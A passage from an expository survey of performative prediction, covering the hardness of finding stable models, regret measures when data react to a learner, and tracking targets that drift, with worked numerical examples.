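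The hardness result holds even with squared loss and a linear response, provided that each parameter has to stay between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows a and b can solve the running example in one line, and without limits on the parameters, a linear response with many parameters only requires solving a system of linear equations. With limits, each parameter may end up at its minimum, at its maximum or in between, and the equations depend on which. With 100 parameters there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, and the proof implies that no known shortcut avoids the difficulty in every case.

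As ρ rises above 1, finding an approximately stable model changes abruptly from tractable to hard, at a point that depends on the accuracy required. Let δ be the tolerance, roughly the most that a better fit could still reduce loss on the current data. Anagnostides and colleagues find hard cases with ρ no greater than about 1 + 68δ, which is 1.07 for a tolerance of 0.001. If ρ exceeds 1 by only a small enough multiple of δ, an algorithm published in 2025 can find an approximately stable model in time polynomial in 1/δ.

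These results concern the computation needed when the response is already fully known. An operator usually has to learn the response by deploying models and refitting. Anagnostides and colleagues prove a separate lower bound for this case: when ρ is only slightly above 1, any method may need a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This bound does not depend on any unproved assumption about PPAD. Its hard cases require a nonlinear response, because an operator could learn a linear one from a modest number of refits.

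Both results describe the worst case, so a particular system with ρ above 1 may still be easy, as the trailer and film were. One can also change the problem by letting the learner randomise over several models, as Farina and Perdomo do, or by penalising large parameters, which can bring ρ back below 1 but also changes which model is stable.

### Prediction sets under feedback

Strong feedback also makes it harder to say how uncertain a prediction is. *Conformal prediction* gives each prediction a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It measures the model's errors on fresh records and makes the sets wide enough to have contained the true outcome for 90% of those records. The guarantee requires future cases to come from the same distribution as the records, a condition that fails if a later model update changes the data.

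Mahrous and Di Pietro asked when an operator can obtain sets that are valid for the data a stable model produces. Their answer depends on a sensitivity L, which uses the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, rather than the earth mover's distance. If L is below 1, the operator can obtain valid sets, but the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², reaching 4 times as many as without feedback at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method with finite data can guarantee valid sets in every such environment unless it sometimes lists every possible outcome.

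The proof uses two environments that look almost the same. In one, an event always happens slightly more often than predicted, so retraining raises the prediction until the event is almost certain. In the other, it always happens slightly less often than predicted, so retraining lowers the prediction until the event almost never happens. If the differences are tiny, the operator cannot tell from any sample of practical size which environment they are in. A set that is valid in both environments must therefore include both the event and its absence.

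L resembles ρ but differs from it. The method that Mahrous and Di Pietro use for models with parameters requires Lβ/γ to be below 1, which is the contraction condition with L in place of ε. When β and γ are equal, as for squared loss in the running example, the two thresholds coincide. Otherwise, a system may be below one threshold but not the other.

### What carries over to neural networks

Neural networks do not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because their loss usually has many separate minima as a function of the parameters. Several models may then fit a log equally well, so there is no unique retrained model, and a small change in the data can move the best fit to a distant minimum.

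Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, recovered part of the theorem by looking at predictions instead of parameters. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even when it is not convex in the parameters. They proved that retraining converges geometrically if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the predictions. They used a stricter measure of sensitivity, the χ² divergence, which is finite only if every model's data cover the same range of possibilities. The theorem therefore covers feedback that makes some kinds of record more common, but not feedback that creates new kinds, such as videos longer than any before. The proof also assumes that each refit finds the exact minimum, which engineers can't guarantee for a large network. Convergence to one set of predictions further requires that averaging the outputs of two models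 always gives another model of the same type. Networks of a fixed size generally lack this property, so for them the proof shows only that retraining ends up near a stable model.

Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, studied stochastic gradient descent on any smooth loss instead of exact refits. They proved that it approaches a *stationary* model, one at which the average slope of the loss on the model's own data is close to zero. The guarantee improves at a rate of 1/√T, but more training cannot remove an error that grows with the sensitivity and with the noise in individual records. The result does not require ρ to be below 1, but it is consistent with the runaway at b = 1.5 because it requires either a bounded loss or a limit on how fast the loss changes with the data, and squared error on an unlimited range has neither.

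*SPRINT-SVRG* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) improved the rate to 1/T and removed the part of the remaining error caused by noise. The method periodically computes the slope over the whole population and uses it to correct the noisy steps in between. In tests that included image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it reached a small slope faster and more steadily than plain stochastic gradient descent. Photographs do not react to a classifier, so the feedback was simulated and the tests do not measure how strongly real users would respond.

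A stationary model need not be stable, because the slope of the loss is also zero at a local minimum when a lower minimum exists elsewhere. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe such models as "good enough" where an exact equilibrium can't be reached. But whether a system stays at one depends on how its engineers update it. A network that has stopped changing under small daily adjustments could still reach a different minimum when they retrain it from scratch on the same log, and deploying that version would change the data again.

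## What regret means when the data react to the learner

Even if a system never settles on one model, an operator can judge the sequence of models by its total loss. *Online learning*, the study of decisions made round after round, compares this total with the loss of a single fixed model. The difference is the learner's *regret*. When deployed models influence the data, there are two ways to make the comparison.

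*External regret* is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best fixed model on the same data. *Policy regret* is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best fixed model on the data that model would have produced if deployed. The two are equal if the data don't react to the learner. A *no-regret* learner has external regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round approaches zero. Comparing the learner with a sequence of changing models is a harder test, which matters when outside conditions drift.

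Suppose a video site decides each week whether to list sensational or accurate titles first, and uploaders copy the kind of title it listed first the week before. On any given set of uploads, listing the sensational titles first keeps a few more visitors. But once most titles are sensational, visitors stop trusting them. The table gives the share of visitors who leave without watching anything.

| Listed first this week | Uploads after a week of accurate titles first | Uploads after a week of sensational titles first |
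|---|---|---|
| Accurate titles | 40% | 90% |
| Sensational titles | 30% | 80% |

The site starts with mostly accurate uploads and lists sensational titles first for a year. It loses 30% of its visitors in the first week and 80% in each of the other 51. Listing accurate titles first would have lost ten percentage points more on each week's uploads, so the site's external regret is zero. But if the site had listed accurate titles first all year, uploaders would have copied those, and it would have lost 40% a week. The weekly shares add up to 41.1 for the site's actual listing and 20.8 for the accurate one, so its policy regret is 20.3.

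External regret ranks the two listings in the wrong order. A site that always lists accurate titles first has an external regret of 5.2, because the sensational listing would have lost only 30% on the same uploads.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives a repeated version in which players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 a round. Players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move earn 0.6 a round, but their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

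In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain that external regret compares the learner with an impossible alternative, one that makes different choices while the data still react to the learner's. A learner can therefore lower its external regret by steering towards data on which every alternative also does badly.

No learner can keep both kinds of regret low on the video site. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that such conflicts exist, but also identifies a setting without them. If two players each use a no-regret algorithm whose choices depend only slightly on the last few moves, both kinds of regret stay low. The uploaders are outside this setting because last week's listing completely determines what they do.

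### One early move punished for ever

Policy regret is the more meaningful measure, but no learner can guarantee that it stays low. In this theory, the *adversary* is whatever determines the losses, hostile or not. It is *adaptive* if the losses can depend on the learner's earlier actions. Arora and colleagues proved that for every learner there is an adaptive adversary that makes its policy regret grow in proportion to T.

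The construction depends only on the learner's first action. Suppose the learner chooses some action first with probability p > 0. Every action has zero loss in the first round. If the learner opened with that action, every action has a loss of 1 in each later round, and otherwise the loss stays at zero. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while playing any other action throughout would have incurred no loss. When there are two actions, the learner must choose one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so the expected policy regret over 1,000 rounds is about 500 or more. External regret is zero because all actions have the same loss within each round.

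Better learning can't help here, because the learner has no information before its first move and anything it learns afterwards comes too late to be useful. Any positive result must therefore restrict how the world reacts.

### Holding each choice for a block of rounds

Arora and colleagues restrict the adversary's memory. If the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions, an ordinary no-regret algorithm can achieve low policy regret by choosing actions less often. The learner repeats each action for a block of τ rounds, with τ greater than m, then gives the algorithm the block's average loss as the loss for a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary's memory contains only the current action, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always used that action.

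On the video site, m is 1. Suppose the site keeps each listing for a block of four weeks. After a sensational block, another sensational block loses 80% of visitors on average, while an accurate one loses 90% in its first week and 40% in each of the next three, an average of 52.5%. After an accurate block, the averages are 67.5% for sensational and 40% for accurate. The accurate listing now looks better after either kind of block, although it looked worse when the listings were compared one week at a time.

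The policy regret of the block method is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R(J) is the ordinary algorithm's external regret over J rounds. The first term counts each block's regret τ times. The second allows for the m rounds at the start of each block when the adversary is still reacting to the previous action, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. Longer blocks shrink the second term but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. In a *bandit* problem, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, the best block length is proportional to T^(1/3) and the policy regret grows as T^(2/3). Halving the average regret per round then takes eight times as many rounds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a 2014 proof by Dekel and colleagues that no bandit method can improve on this rate in general.

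Bounding the opponent's memory is not enough to keep policy regret low when each round is itself a sequence of steps. A policy must then specify an action for every situation, so the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) proved in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* that a learner may have to try a large share of these policies, even if the opponent has a short memory and reacts by a fixed rule. If the opponent also reacts similarly to similar policies, the learner can achieve policy regret of order √T. This is better than T^(2/3) because the opponent's rule never changes, so the learner can gradually work it out.

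*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) reaches the same rate for learners that observe only part of the situation. The method keeps one policy within each block, doubles the maximum block length each time, and ends a block early if the data do not fit the model behind the policy. It also works when the opponent's memory fades geometrically instead of stopping after m rounds. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) allows unlimited memory but limits the total strength of the reaction to about √T, which rules out the permanent punishment because its total strength is proportional to T.

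### A stable mixture from any no-regret learner

External regret is a poor measure of success but the right one for stability, because both compare models only on the data that the deployed model produced. A single stable model may not exist when a small change in the model can cause a jump in the data, and Anagnostides and colleagues showed that finding one can be intractable when feedback is strong. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by randomising over several models.

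Let θ₁, …, θ_T be the models that a no-regret learner deployed, and let the *uniform mixture* be the rule that picks one of them with equal probability. Farina and Perdomo proved that for every alternative model θ′,

average of L(θₜ, D(θₜ)) ≤ average of L(θ′, D(θₜ)) + Regret(T)/T,

where both averages run over the T deployed models and Regret(T) is an upper limit on the learner's external regret. No single model would therefore do much better on the mixture's own data. The loss must be bounded, but the distribution map can be anything, including one that jumps.

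In the proof, θ′ is a fixed alternative to the learner's models. In each round, the learner deploys θₜ and then receives a record drawn from D(θₜ). The difference in loss between θₜ and θ′ on that record may differ from its average over D(θₜ), but the expected error is zero because the learner chooses θₜ before the record is drawn. Averaged over the T rounds, the true difference in loss therefore equals, in expectation, the difference on the records the learner saw, which is at most Regret(T)/T. The proof doesn't require comparing D at two different models, so it holds however abruptly D changes.

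To deploy a mixture, an operator keeps the old versions and draws one at random for each new case. In Farina and Perdomo's example, Wisconsin's education department would draw a model for each student, and the student would respond to that model's prediction. Two students with identical records could then get different labels. Drawing a model for each person also assumes that people don't affect one another. Drivers on the same road do affect one another, so a navigation service would have to draw one forecast for everybody and change it from day to day.

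The threshold example, in which every outcome is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise, has no stable model. Under squared loss, fitting only the latest batch sets θ to the last outcome, while fitting all past data sets it to the average of all outcomes so far.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fitted to the latest batch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model fitted to all past data | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
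| Outcome in both cases | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both learners see the same outcomes, for which the best fixed model is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4 per round. The first learner loses 1 in every round, so its average regret stays at 0.75. The second approaches 1/2, and its average regret falls from 0.30 after 6 rounds to 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. The mixture is nearly stable because some of its models are at 1/2 and others are just above it, so it produces both outcomes equally often. In this example, its loss also approaches that of the optimal model.

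For strongly convex losses, fitting all past data reduces the mixture's instability at a rate of log(T)/T. For losses that are only convex, gradient descent achieves a rate of 1/√T. Reaching high accuracy at these rates takes many deployments, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method for convex losses that needs roughly d · log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters and δ the tolerance. The method uses the average slope of the loss on each deployment's data to rule out part of the remaining parameter range. It then calculates the mixture's weights without further deployments. Because the number of deployments grows with d, the method reduces deployments most for small models that need high accuracy.

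The method also produces a single stable model when the contraction factor ρ is at most 1, because the average of the mixture's parameters is then stable to within δ. Without a convex loss, however, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. In one constructed case, for every possible mixture, some single model does better by at least 1/4 on that mixture's own data. The theorem therefore does not automatically extend to neural networks.

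### What stability leaves open

Farina and Perdomo argue that their result helps explain why common learning procedures prevent runaway feedback, but this is true only in a limited sense. In the running example with a = 2, b = 1.5 and a 10-minute video, fitting all past data gives predictions of 0, 2, 3.5, 4.75 and 5.84. These continue to rise towards the stable limit of 10, only more slowly than when each refit uses just the latest batch.

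The guarantee also doesn't cover the loss under models that the learner never deployed. Farina and Perdomo extend the guarantee to data that depend on the whole history of deployments. By that standard, the site that always lists sensational titles first is stable, but it loses twice as many visitors as it would with accurate titles. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that in the worst cases a stable solution can have the highest loss of all.

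The theorem also doesn't limit the harm done before the mixture becomes stable. A uniform mixture keeps repeating the early mistakes. After 100 rounds of the threshold example, it still gives the opening predictions of 0 and 1, both as wrong as possible, to two people in every 100. Low policy regret wouldn't rule out harm that the loss doesn't measure, either. In the simulated hospital where clinicians always follow the model, predicting death for everyone has zero loss and therefore no regret of either kind.

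### Exploring to find the optimal model

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) measures regret against the optimal model. This is the same as policy regret when the data depend only on the current model. Methods that converge to a stable model generally keep accumulating this regret. In the biased-coin example, the stable model's loss exceeds the optimal model's by 0.0022 per round, so a bank that kept the stable model would add 2.2 to its regret every 1,000 rounds, even though its external regret would be zero.

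To do better, the bank has to deploy models other than the one that best fits its data, but it doesn't have to try them all. Records from one deployed model θ show how any other model θ′ would perform on D(θ). If the bank knows a limit on the sensitivity ε, it knows how far the data could move when it switches to θ′. Jagadeesan and colleagues use both facts to calculate upper and lower limits on the loss of every untried model, and discard any model whose lower limit is above the lowest upper limit.

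In the coin example, θ can range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the shift in the data can change the loss by at most 0.25 per unit change in θ. Suppose the bank has deployed the stable model, θ = 0.133, and has plenty of records. On these data, a model at distance r from the stable one has an extra loss of r², and the shift in the data can reduce this by at most 0.25r. Every model more than 0.25 away must therefore be worse, so after one deployment the bank can rule out every θ above 0.383 or below −0.117. It can find the optimum at 0.2 only by deploying other values in between.

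This gets much harder with more parameters. The regret bound includes a term that grows as T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d measures how many directions the learner has to search and is at most the number of parameters. By this bound, halving the average regret takes 8 times as many rounds when d is 1 and 4,096 times as many when d is 10. If the data shift linearly with the parameters, as in the running example, regret grows only as √T. The general method also requires knowing a limit on ε, which Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge is usually unknown.

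They also warn that every experiment affects real people. If the bank tried θ = 0.35, which the first deployment did not rule out, the default rate in the x = +1 group would rise from 63.3% to 68.8%, and the rate in the other group would fall by the same amount. Discarding bad models without deploying them avoids some of this harm, but the remaining experiments would still harm borrowers in the x = +1 group.

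## How fast a target can move before learning falls behind

External and policy regret both compare a learner with one fixed model, which is a weak test when conditions change. Suppose the best prediction is 0 for the first half of T rounds and 1 for the second half, and the loss is the squared error. The best fixed prediction is 1/2, which loses 1/4 in every round, while a forecaster who switched from 0 to 1 at the halfway point would lose nothing. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) use an equivalent example in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* to show that a learner can match the best fixed choice and still lose T/4 more than necessary.

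*Dynamic regret* is the learner's loss minus the loss of a sequence of best models that may change every round. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* that it is never smaller than regret against a fixed model, because the sequence can repeat one model throughout. *Path length* is the total distance that the best or stable model moves over the period. In the example it is 1, and it would also be 1 if the best prediction had risen in a hundred steps of 0.01. Some bounds use the number of changes instead of the distance. In *Tracking the Best Expert Privately*, Asi, Raman and Saha (2025) cite a known rate of √(TS log N) for a learner that chooses among N options and competes with sequences that switch at most S times.

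That rate holds even when the losses depend on the learner's past choices, but only because the comparison sequence is evaluated on the losses those choices produced. The video site that always lists sensational titles first has zero dynamic regret in this sense, because that listing is the better one for each week's uploads, but its policy regret is still large.

### The lag behind outside drift

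Suppose that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ, and that outside drift then moves the stable model by at most Δ. If eₜ is the distance at the start of round t, then

eₜ₊₁ ≤ ρeₜ + Δ.

The initial distance shrinks geometrically. The target's moves contribute at most Δ + ρΔ + ρ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − ρ), so the distance settles at or below this value. With Δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.2 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.0 at ρ = 0.9.

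In the running example, y = a + bθ, the lag reaches the limit if b is positive and the drift is steady. If b is −0.5, a steady drift of 0.1 leaves a lag of only 0.1/1.5, or 0.067, because the feedback makes each correction overshoot in the direction the target moves next. A target that moved back and forth by 0.1 would raise the lag to 0.2 again.

Positive feedback also makes the target move faster. The stable prediction is a/(1 − b), so if a rises by 0.05 minutes a week, the stable prediction rises by 0.1 minutes a week at b = 0.5 and by 0.5 minutes a week at b = 0.9. The lags are then 0.2 and 5 minutes. The lag grows with 1/(1 − b)² because feedback both speeds up the target and slows the predictions' approach to it.

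Most of this lag would not show up in the site's log. Today's viewing times already reflect today's low prediction, so the prediction falls short of the average outcome by only 1 − b times its distance from the stable value. At b = 0.9, engineers would see an error of half a minute when the prediction was 5 minutes below the value retraining would reach if the drift stopped.

Retraining more often reduces the lag, as long as each refit still has enough data. If the site retrained daily instead of weekly, the target would move a seventh as far between refits, and the lag at b = 0.5 would fall from 0.2 minutes to about 0.03.

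### A target that recedes

More frequent updates don't help in the same way when the learner's own steps move the target. Let g be the gap between the outcome and the prediction. The learner closes a fraction η of it, and the outcome then recedes by κ times the learner's step. The new gap is

g − ηg + κηg = [1 − η(1 − κ)] · g.

In the running example, κ is the feedback coefficient b. At κ = 0.5, a full correction halves the gap. At κ = 1, the outcome moves away as far as the prediction moves toward it, so the gap stays the same whatever the step size. At κ = 1.5, a full correction widens the gap by 50%, and a correction of one tenth widens it by 5%. Making ten of these small corrections in the time one full correction takes would widen the gap by 63%, so updating faster makes the problem slightly worse.

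The gap therefore closes only if κ is below 1. If κ is below −1, the outcome moves towards the learner so strongly that full corrections overshoot, but small enough steps still close the gap. When outside drift also moves the outcome by δ between updates, a converging learner's gap settles at δ/(η(1 − κ)). Updating more often reduces δ but does not change κ.

Strong feedback can leave the learner with no target. In *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021) give a case that amounts to the running example with predictions restricted to zero or more. With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the only fixed point is −4, which the restriction rules out, so no stable prediction exists.

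### When only part of the data reacts

On a real platform, some records react to the model and others change for their own reasons. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the data in round t as a mixture,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · D(θ) + αₜ · Pₜ.

D(θ) is the usual distribution map. Pₜ is a distribution that may change over time but doesn't depend on the model, and αₜ is the share of the data that comes from Pₜ. On the video site, Pₜ might describe viewers who follow links from elsewhere and never see the ranking.

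Each round has its own stable model. Lee and Zrnic prove that one retraining multiplies the model's distance from it by at most (1 − αₜ)ρ, where ρ = εβ/γ as before. Retraining can therefore track the stable model whenever ρ′ = (1 − α_min)ρ is below 1, where α_min is the smallest outside share in the period. At ρ = 1.5, where retraining could otherwise diverge, an outside share of more than a third is enough. For example, a share of 40% gives ρ′ = 0.9.

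They measure success by *stability regret*, which is the learner's loss on the data it produces minus the loss of each round's stable model on the data which that model would produce. For repeated retraining they prove

stability regret ≤ L/(1 − ρ′) · (initial distance + path length).

Here L is the most that a model's loss after deployment can change per unit change in its parameters, and the path length is measured along the sequence of stable models. The proof sums the lag inequality over all rounds to bound the total distance, then multiplies by L to convert distance into loss.

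This bound becomes vacuous as ρ′ approaches 1. It also weakens if the target never slows down, because the path length then grows in proportion to T. The bound on average regret per round is then LΔ/(1 − ρ′). If losses lie between 0 and 1, L is 1 and Δ is 0.1, this reaches 1, the largest possible regret, when ρ′ is 0.9. Stability regret can be negative, because the optimal model may have a lower loss than the stable one.

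Lee and Zrnic also bound how far the stable model moves between rounds. This bound rises with the drift in Pₜ, weighted by Pₜ's share, and with any change in that share. Suppose visitors from other sites always watch for 6 minutes, while the rest follow the running example with a = 2 and b = 0.5. If the outside share rises from 20% to 40%, the stable prediction rises from 4.67 to 5.14 minutes, although neither group has changed its behaviour.

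A larger outside share weakens the feedback but brings more drift into the data, so it can either lengthen or shorten the lag. In the running example with b = 0.9, if the outside group's average viewing time rises by a fixed amount each week, the lag is 0.8 times that weekly rise when the outside share is 1%, 2.8 times when it is 11%, and 1 times when it is 100%. The lag is worst when a small outside group drifts inside a strongly reactive population.

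Lee and Zrnic tested the trade-off in a credit-scoring simulation based on records of 30,000 card holders. One group changed whatever features it could to get a better score, and the other did not respond to the model. When the researchers redrew the second group's average features at random every round, regret was lower if that group's share shrank quickly. When the group stayed the same, regret was lowest if it made up all the data. The simulation follows the theory's assumptions, including an outside share that the model can't influence. A real ranking might break that assumption, for instance by persuading visitors from elsewhere to browse the home page.

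Tracking the optimal model is much harder, because it requires exploration. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that splits the population in two each round, deploys slightly different models to the halves, and steps towards the one with the lower loss. Its regret against the optimal models is of order

d√T · (1 + path length),

where d is the number of parameters and the path length is that of the optimal models. The guarantee requires the loss after deployment to be convex. Under a further condition on the distribution map, this holds if (1 − αₜ)ρ is at most 1/2. The coin example has the same threshold, since its loss curves upwards only if c is below 1/2.

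Ignoring constants, the bound is vacuous unless d(1 + path length) is below √T. With 10 parameters and 10,000 rounds, the optimal model must move a total distance of less than 9 for the bound to be informative. If the optimal model moves by a fixed amount every round, the bound eventually exceeds any possible loss. With a single deployment per round, the bound is of order √d · T^(3/4) · (1 + path length), which lowers the limit in the 10-parameter example from 9 to about 2.

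### Noise and lag

The lag formula assumes that each refit finds exactly the best model for the current data. With few records, a refit also fits chance variation. Small steps average out this noise but slow the learner's response to real change.

Cutler and colleagues quantify the trade-off for stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size η. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the slope as estimated from the records, and let Δ again be the target's movement per round. Up to a constant factor, the expected squared distance from the target after t steps is at most

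(1 − γη)ᵗ · (initial distance)² + ησ²/γ + (Δ/(γη))².

The initial error fades away, which leaves a noise term that grows with the step size and a lag term that shrinks with it. Their sum is smallest at

η = min{ 1/(2M), (2Δ²/(γσ²))^(1/3) },

where M is the most that the slope of the loss changes per unit of the parameters. If the cap of 1/(2M) doesn't bind, the squared error is of order (Δσ²/γ²)^(2/3). Doubling the speed of the target then raises the squared error by a factor of about 1.6. When Δ/σ is at least √(γ/(16M³)), drift matters so much more than noise that the learner should take steps about as large as it could without any noise.

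The same results hold under self-induced shift for a learner that tracks the stable model. Cutler and colleagues replace γ with γ − εβ, which equals γ(1 − ρ), and let Δ be the movement of the stable model. The guarantee again stops applying when ρ reaches 1.

Suppose a video gets 25 views a day and individual viewing times have a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so the standard deviation of the daily average is 0.8 minutes. The feedback coefficient b is 0.5, and outside drift raises a by 0.025 minutes a day, so the stable prediction rises by 0.05 minutes a day. Each night the site moves its prediction a fraction η of the way towards that day's average. If the loss is half the squared error, η is the step size, and γ and M are both 1. The table gives the exact long-run errors in minutes.

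| Fraction of the gap closed each night | Average lag | Standard deviation from noise | Root-mean-square distance from the stable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 2.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The formula gives η = 0.25. This is slightly below the true optimum, which is near 0.3 with an error of 0.56, because the formula comes from an upper bound. A full refit to each day's data has the smallest lag in the table, but it mostly follows noise.

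Without feedback, the formula would give a step size of 0.125, and the error would be 0.29 minutes. Feedback of 0.5 therefore doubles both the best step size and the error. An engineer who considered only the drift in *a* would choose too small a step.

Cutler and colleagues show that when the initial error is large, a learner reaches the same accuracy sooner by starting with large steps and reducing them in stages than by using a constant step. Each reduction sets the step size halfway between its current value and the best one. The learner should not reduce its steps to zero, as it could with a fixed target. Lee and Zrnic analyze gradient descent with one record per deployment and steps that shrink roughly as 1/t. With these steps, their guarantee requires the target's movements to shrink faster than 1/t, and they don't know whether a better analysis could remove this requirement.

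A bound on the expected error describes an average over many runs, but a deployed system goes through only one. Cutler and colleagues therefore also prove bounds that hold with any chosen probability below 1. If p is the accepted chance that the bound fails, the bound on the squared error grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

### How much drift any learner can tolerate

Besbes and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds for several kinds of problem, which show the best that any algorithm can do. They measure drift by a *variation budget* V, the sum over all rounds of the largest change in any model's loss from one round to the next. (For strongly convex losses, they count only models in the region that the successive best models span.) The table gives the order of the lowest dynamic regret that any method can guarantee, assuming V is at least 1 for the moving target. For strongly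 convex losses with noisy slopes, the order for a fixed target is log T.

| Loss | What the learner observes | Fixed target | Moving target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Noisy slopes | √T | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
| Strongly convex | Noisy slopes | log T | √(VT) |
| Strongly convex | Noisy losses only | √T | V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |

If the total change V grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, so does the dynamic regret of every method. A learner's average loss can therefore approach that of the best changing sequence of decisions only if the average change per round tends to zero.

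For convex losses, a learner can achieve the T^(2/3) rate by restarting an ordinary no-regret algorithm from scratch every B rounds. Within each block, it loses about √B more than the best fixed model for that block, which adds up to T/√B over all T rounds. Those fixed models together lose at most 2BV more than the best changing sequence. The two excess losses balance when B is about (T/V)^(2/3). When T is 1,000, that is 100 rounds if V is 1 and 25 rounds if V is 8.

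Choosing B requires an estimate of V, and underestimating V can weaken the regret guarantee considerably. Besbes and colleagues consider a strongly convex problem with noisy losses in which B is chosen for a constant V, but V grows as T^(1/4). The guarantee is then T^(11/12), instead of the T^(3/4) that a correct estimate would give. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is an average regret of 0.46 instead of 0.10.

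The analysis also covers losses that change in response to the learner, as long as the total change stays within the budget. Shift that the learner causes counts toward the same budget as outside drift. Without outside drift, a learner with ρ below 1 uses only a limited amount of the budget, because its updates add up to a finite distance. A learner that cycles endlessly between two models changes the losses by the same amount every round, so V grows in proportion to T and the guarantee fails.

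In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) ask how much drift a learner can tolerate while keeping to a given error rate. Their learner classifies one random case at a time and then sees the right answer, while the correct rule slowly changes. The drift rate Δ is the probability that two successive rules disagree on a random case. The result depends on the *VC dimension* v of the class of possible rules, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way.

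The general method keeps the probability of a mistake at or below q if the drift rate is at most c₁q²/(v ln(1/q)), where c₁ is a constant. A variant that is faster to compute for many classes tolerates a rate of up to c₂q²/(v² ln(1/q)). For rules that divide an n-dimensional space by a flat boundary, or that mark out a box with sides parallel to the axes, no method can tolerate a rate above c₃q²/n when q is below 1/12.

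A rough calculation shows why the drift limit scales with the square of the error rate. Learning a fixed rule to within an error of q takes about v/q examples. While the learner collects them, the rule moves by about Δv/q, and that movement must not exceed q. So Δ can be at most about q²/v, and halving the error rate requires a quarter of the drift rate. Helmbold and Long's method therefore fits only the most recent examples, on the order of (v/q) log(1/q) of them.

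The limit on drift is stricter if the distribution of cases also drifts and there may be no rule that fits the data perfectly. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* cites proofs that the best achievable error is of order (vΔ)^(1/3) when the joint distribution of cases and labels drifts by at most Δ per round. Comparing imperfect rules to within q takes about v/q² examples, so the same calculation limits Δ to about q³/v, and halving the error requires drift to be eight times slower. The T^(2/3) rate has the same form, because it corresponds to an average regret per round of order (V/T)^(1/3).

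Helmbold and Long fix the whole sequence of correct rules before the learner sees any examples. The drift rates they find tolerable therefore apply to drift the learner doesn't cause. A learner whose own updates change the correct rule could fall behind at a lower rate of drift.

### Large networks

The tracking guarantees don't extend to large neural networks. Most of the guarantees divide by γ, the least curvature of the loss, and a network's loss is usually flat in some directions, so the bound on the lag is infinite even if the predictions track the target closely. Path length can also be large when nothing important has moved, because very different parameters can produce the same predictions. With a million parameters, the d√T bound is vacuous for the first trillion rounds, even if the optimal model never moves.

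The lower bounds do carry over to networks, because a method that could track every rule a network can represent could also track the simpler rules among them. A network that can represent any flat boundary is therefore subject to Helmbold and Long's limit of c₃q²/n. But this limit describes the worst-case drift, and real drift is often partly predictable. A model that has the date as a feature can learn how school holidays affect viewing, and the holidays then no longer count as drift. In reinforcement learning, Fei and colleagues proved a smaller regret bound for a version of their algorithm that predicts changes instead of only reacting to them.

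None of these papers shows how far a large network will lag in practice. Lee and Zrnic note that it remains open whether matching lower bounds hold and whether the assumptions about the loss and the distribution map can be weakened. Because they use a distribution map, they also assume that the data respond immediately to the deployed model and don't depend on earlier versions.

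## Environments that respond slowly or remember past versions

Habits, markets and institutions change gradually, starting from where the previous deployment left them, but a distribution map leaves out earlier deployments. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the mix of user groups shifts with the model's accuracy on each group, so the same model can produce different data depending on how many users remain in each group.

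Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a *transition map*, Tr. If dₜ₋₁ is the previous data distribution and the operator deploys θₜ, the next distribution is

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ).

Earlier models matter only through their effect on the previous distribution, dₜ₋₁. A *stable pair* is a model and a distribution where the model is the best fit to the distribution and deploying the model leaves the distribution unchanged.

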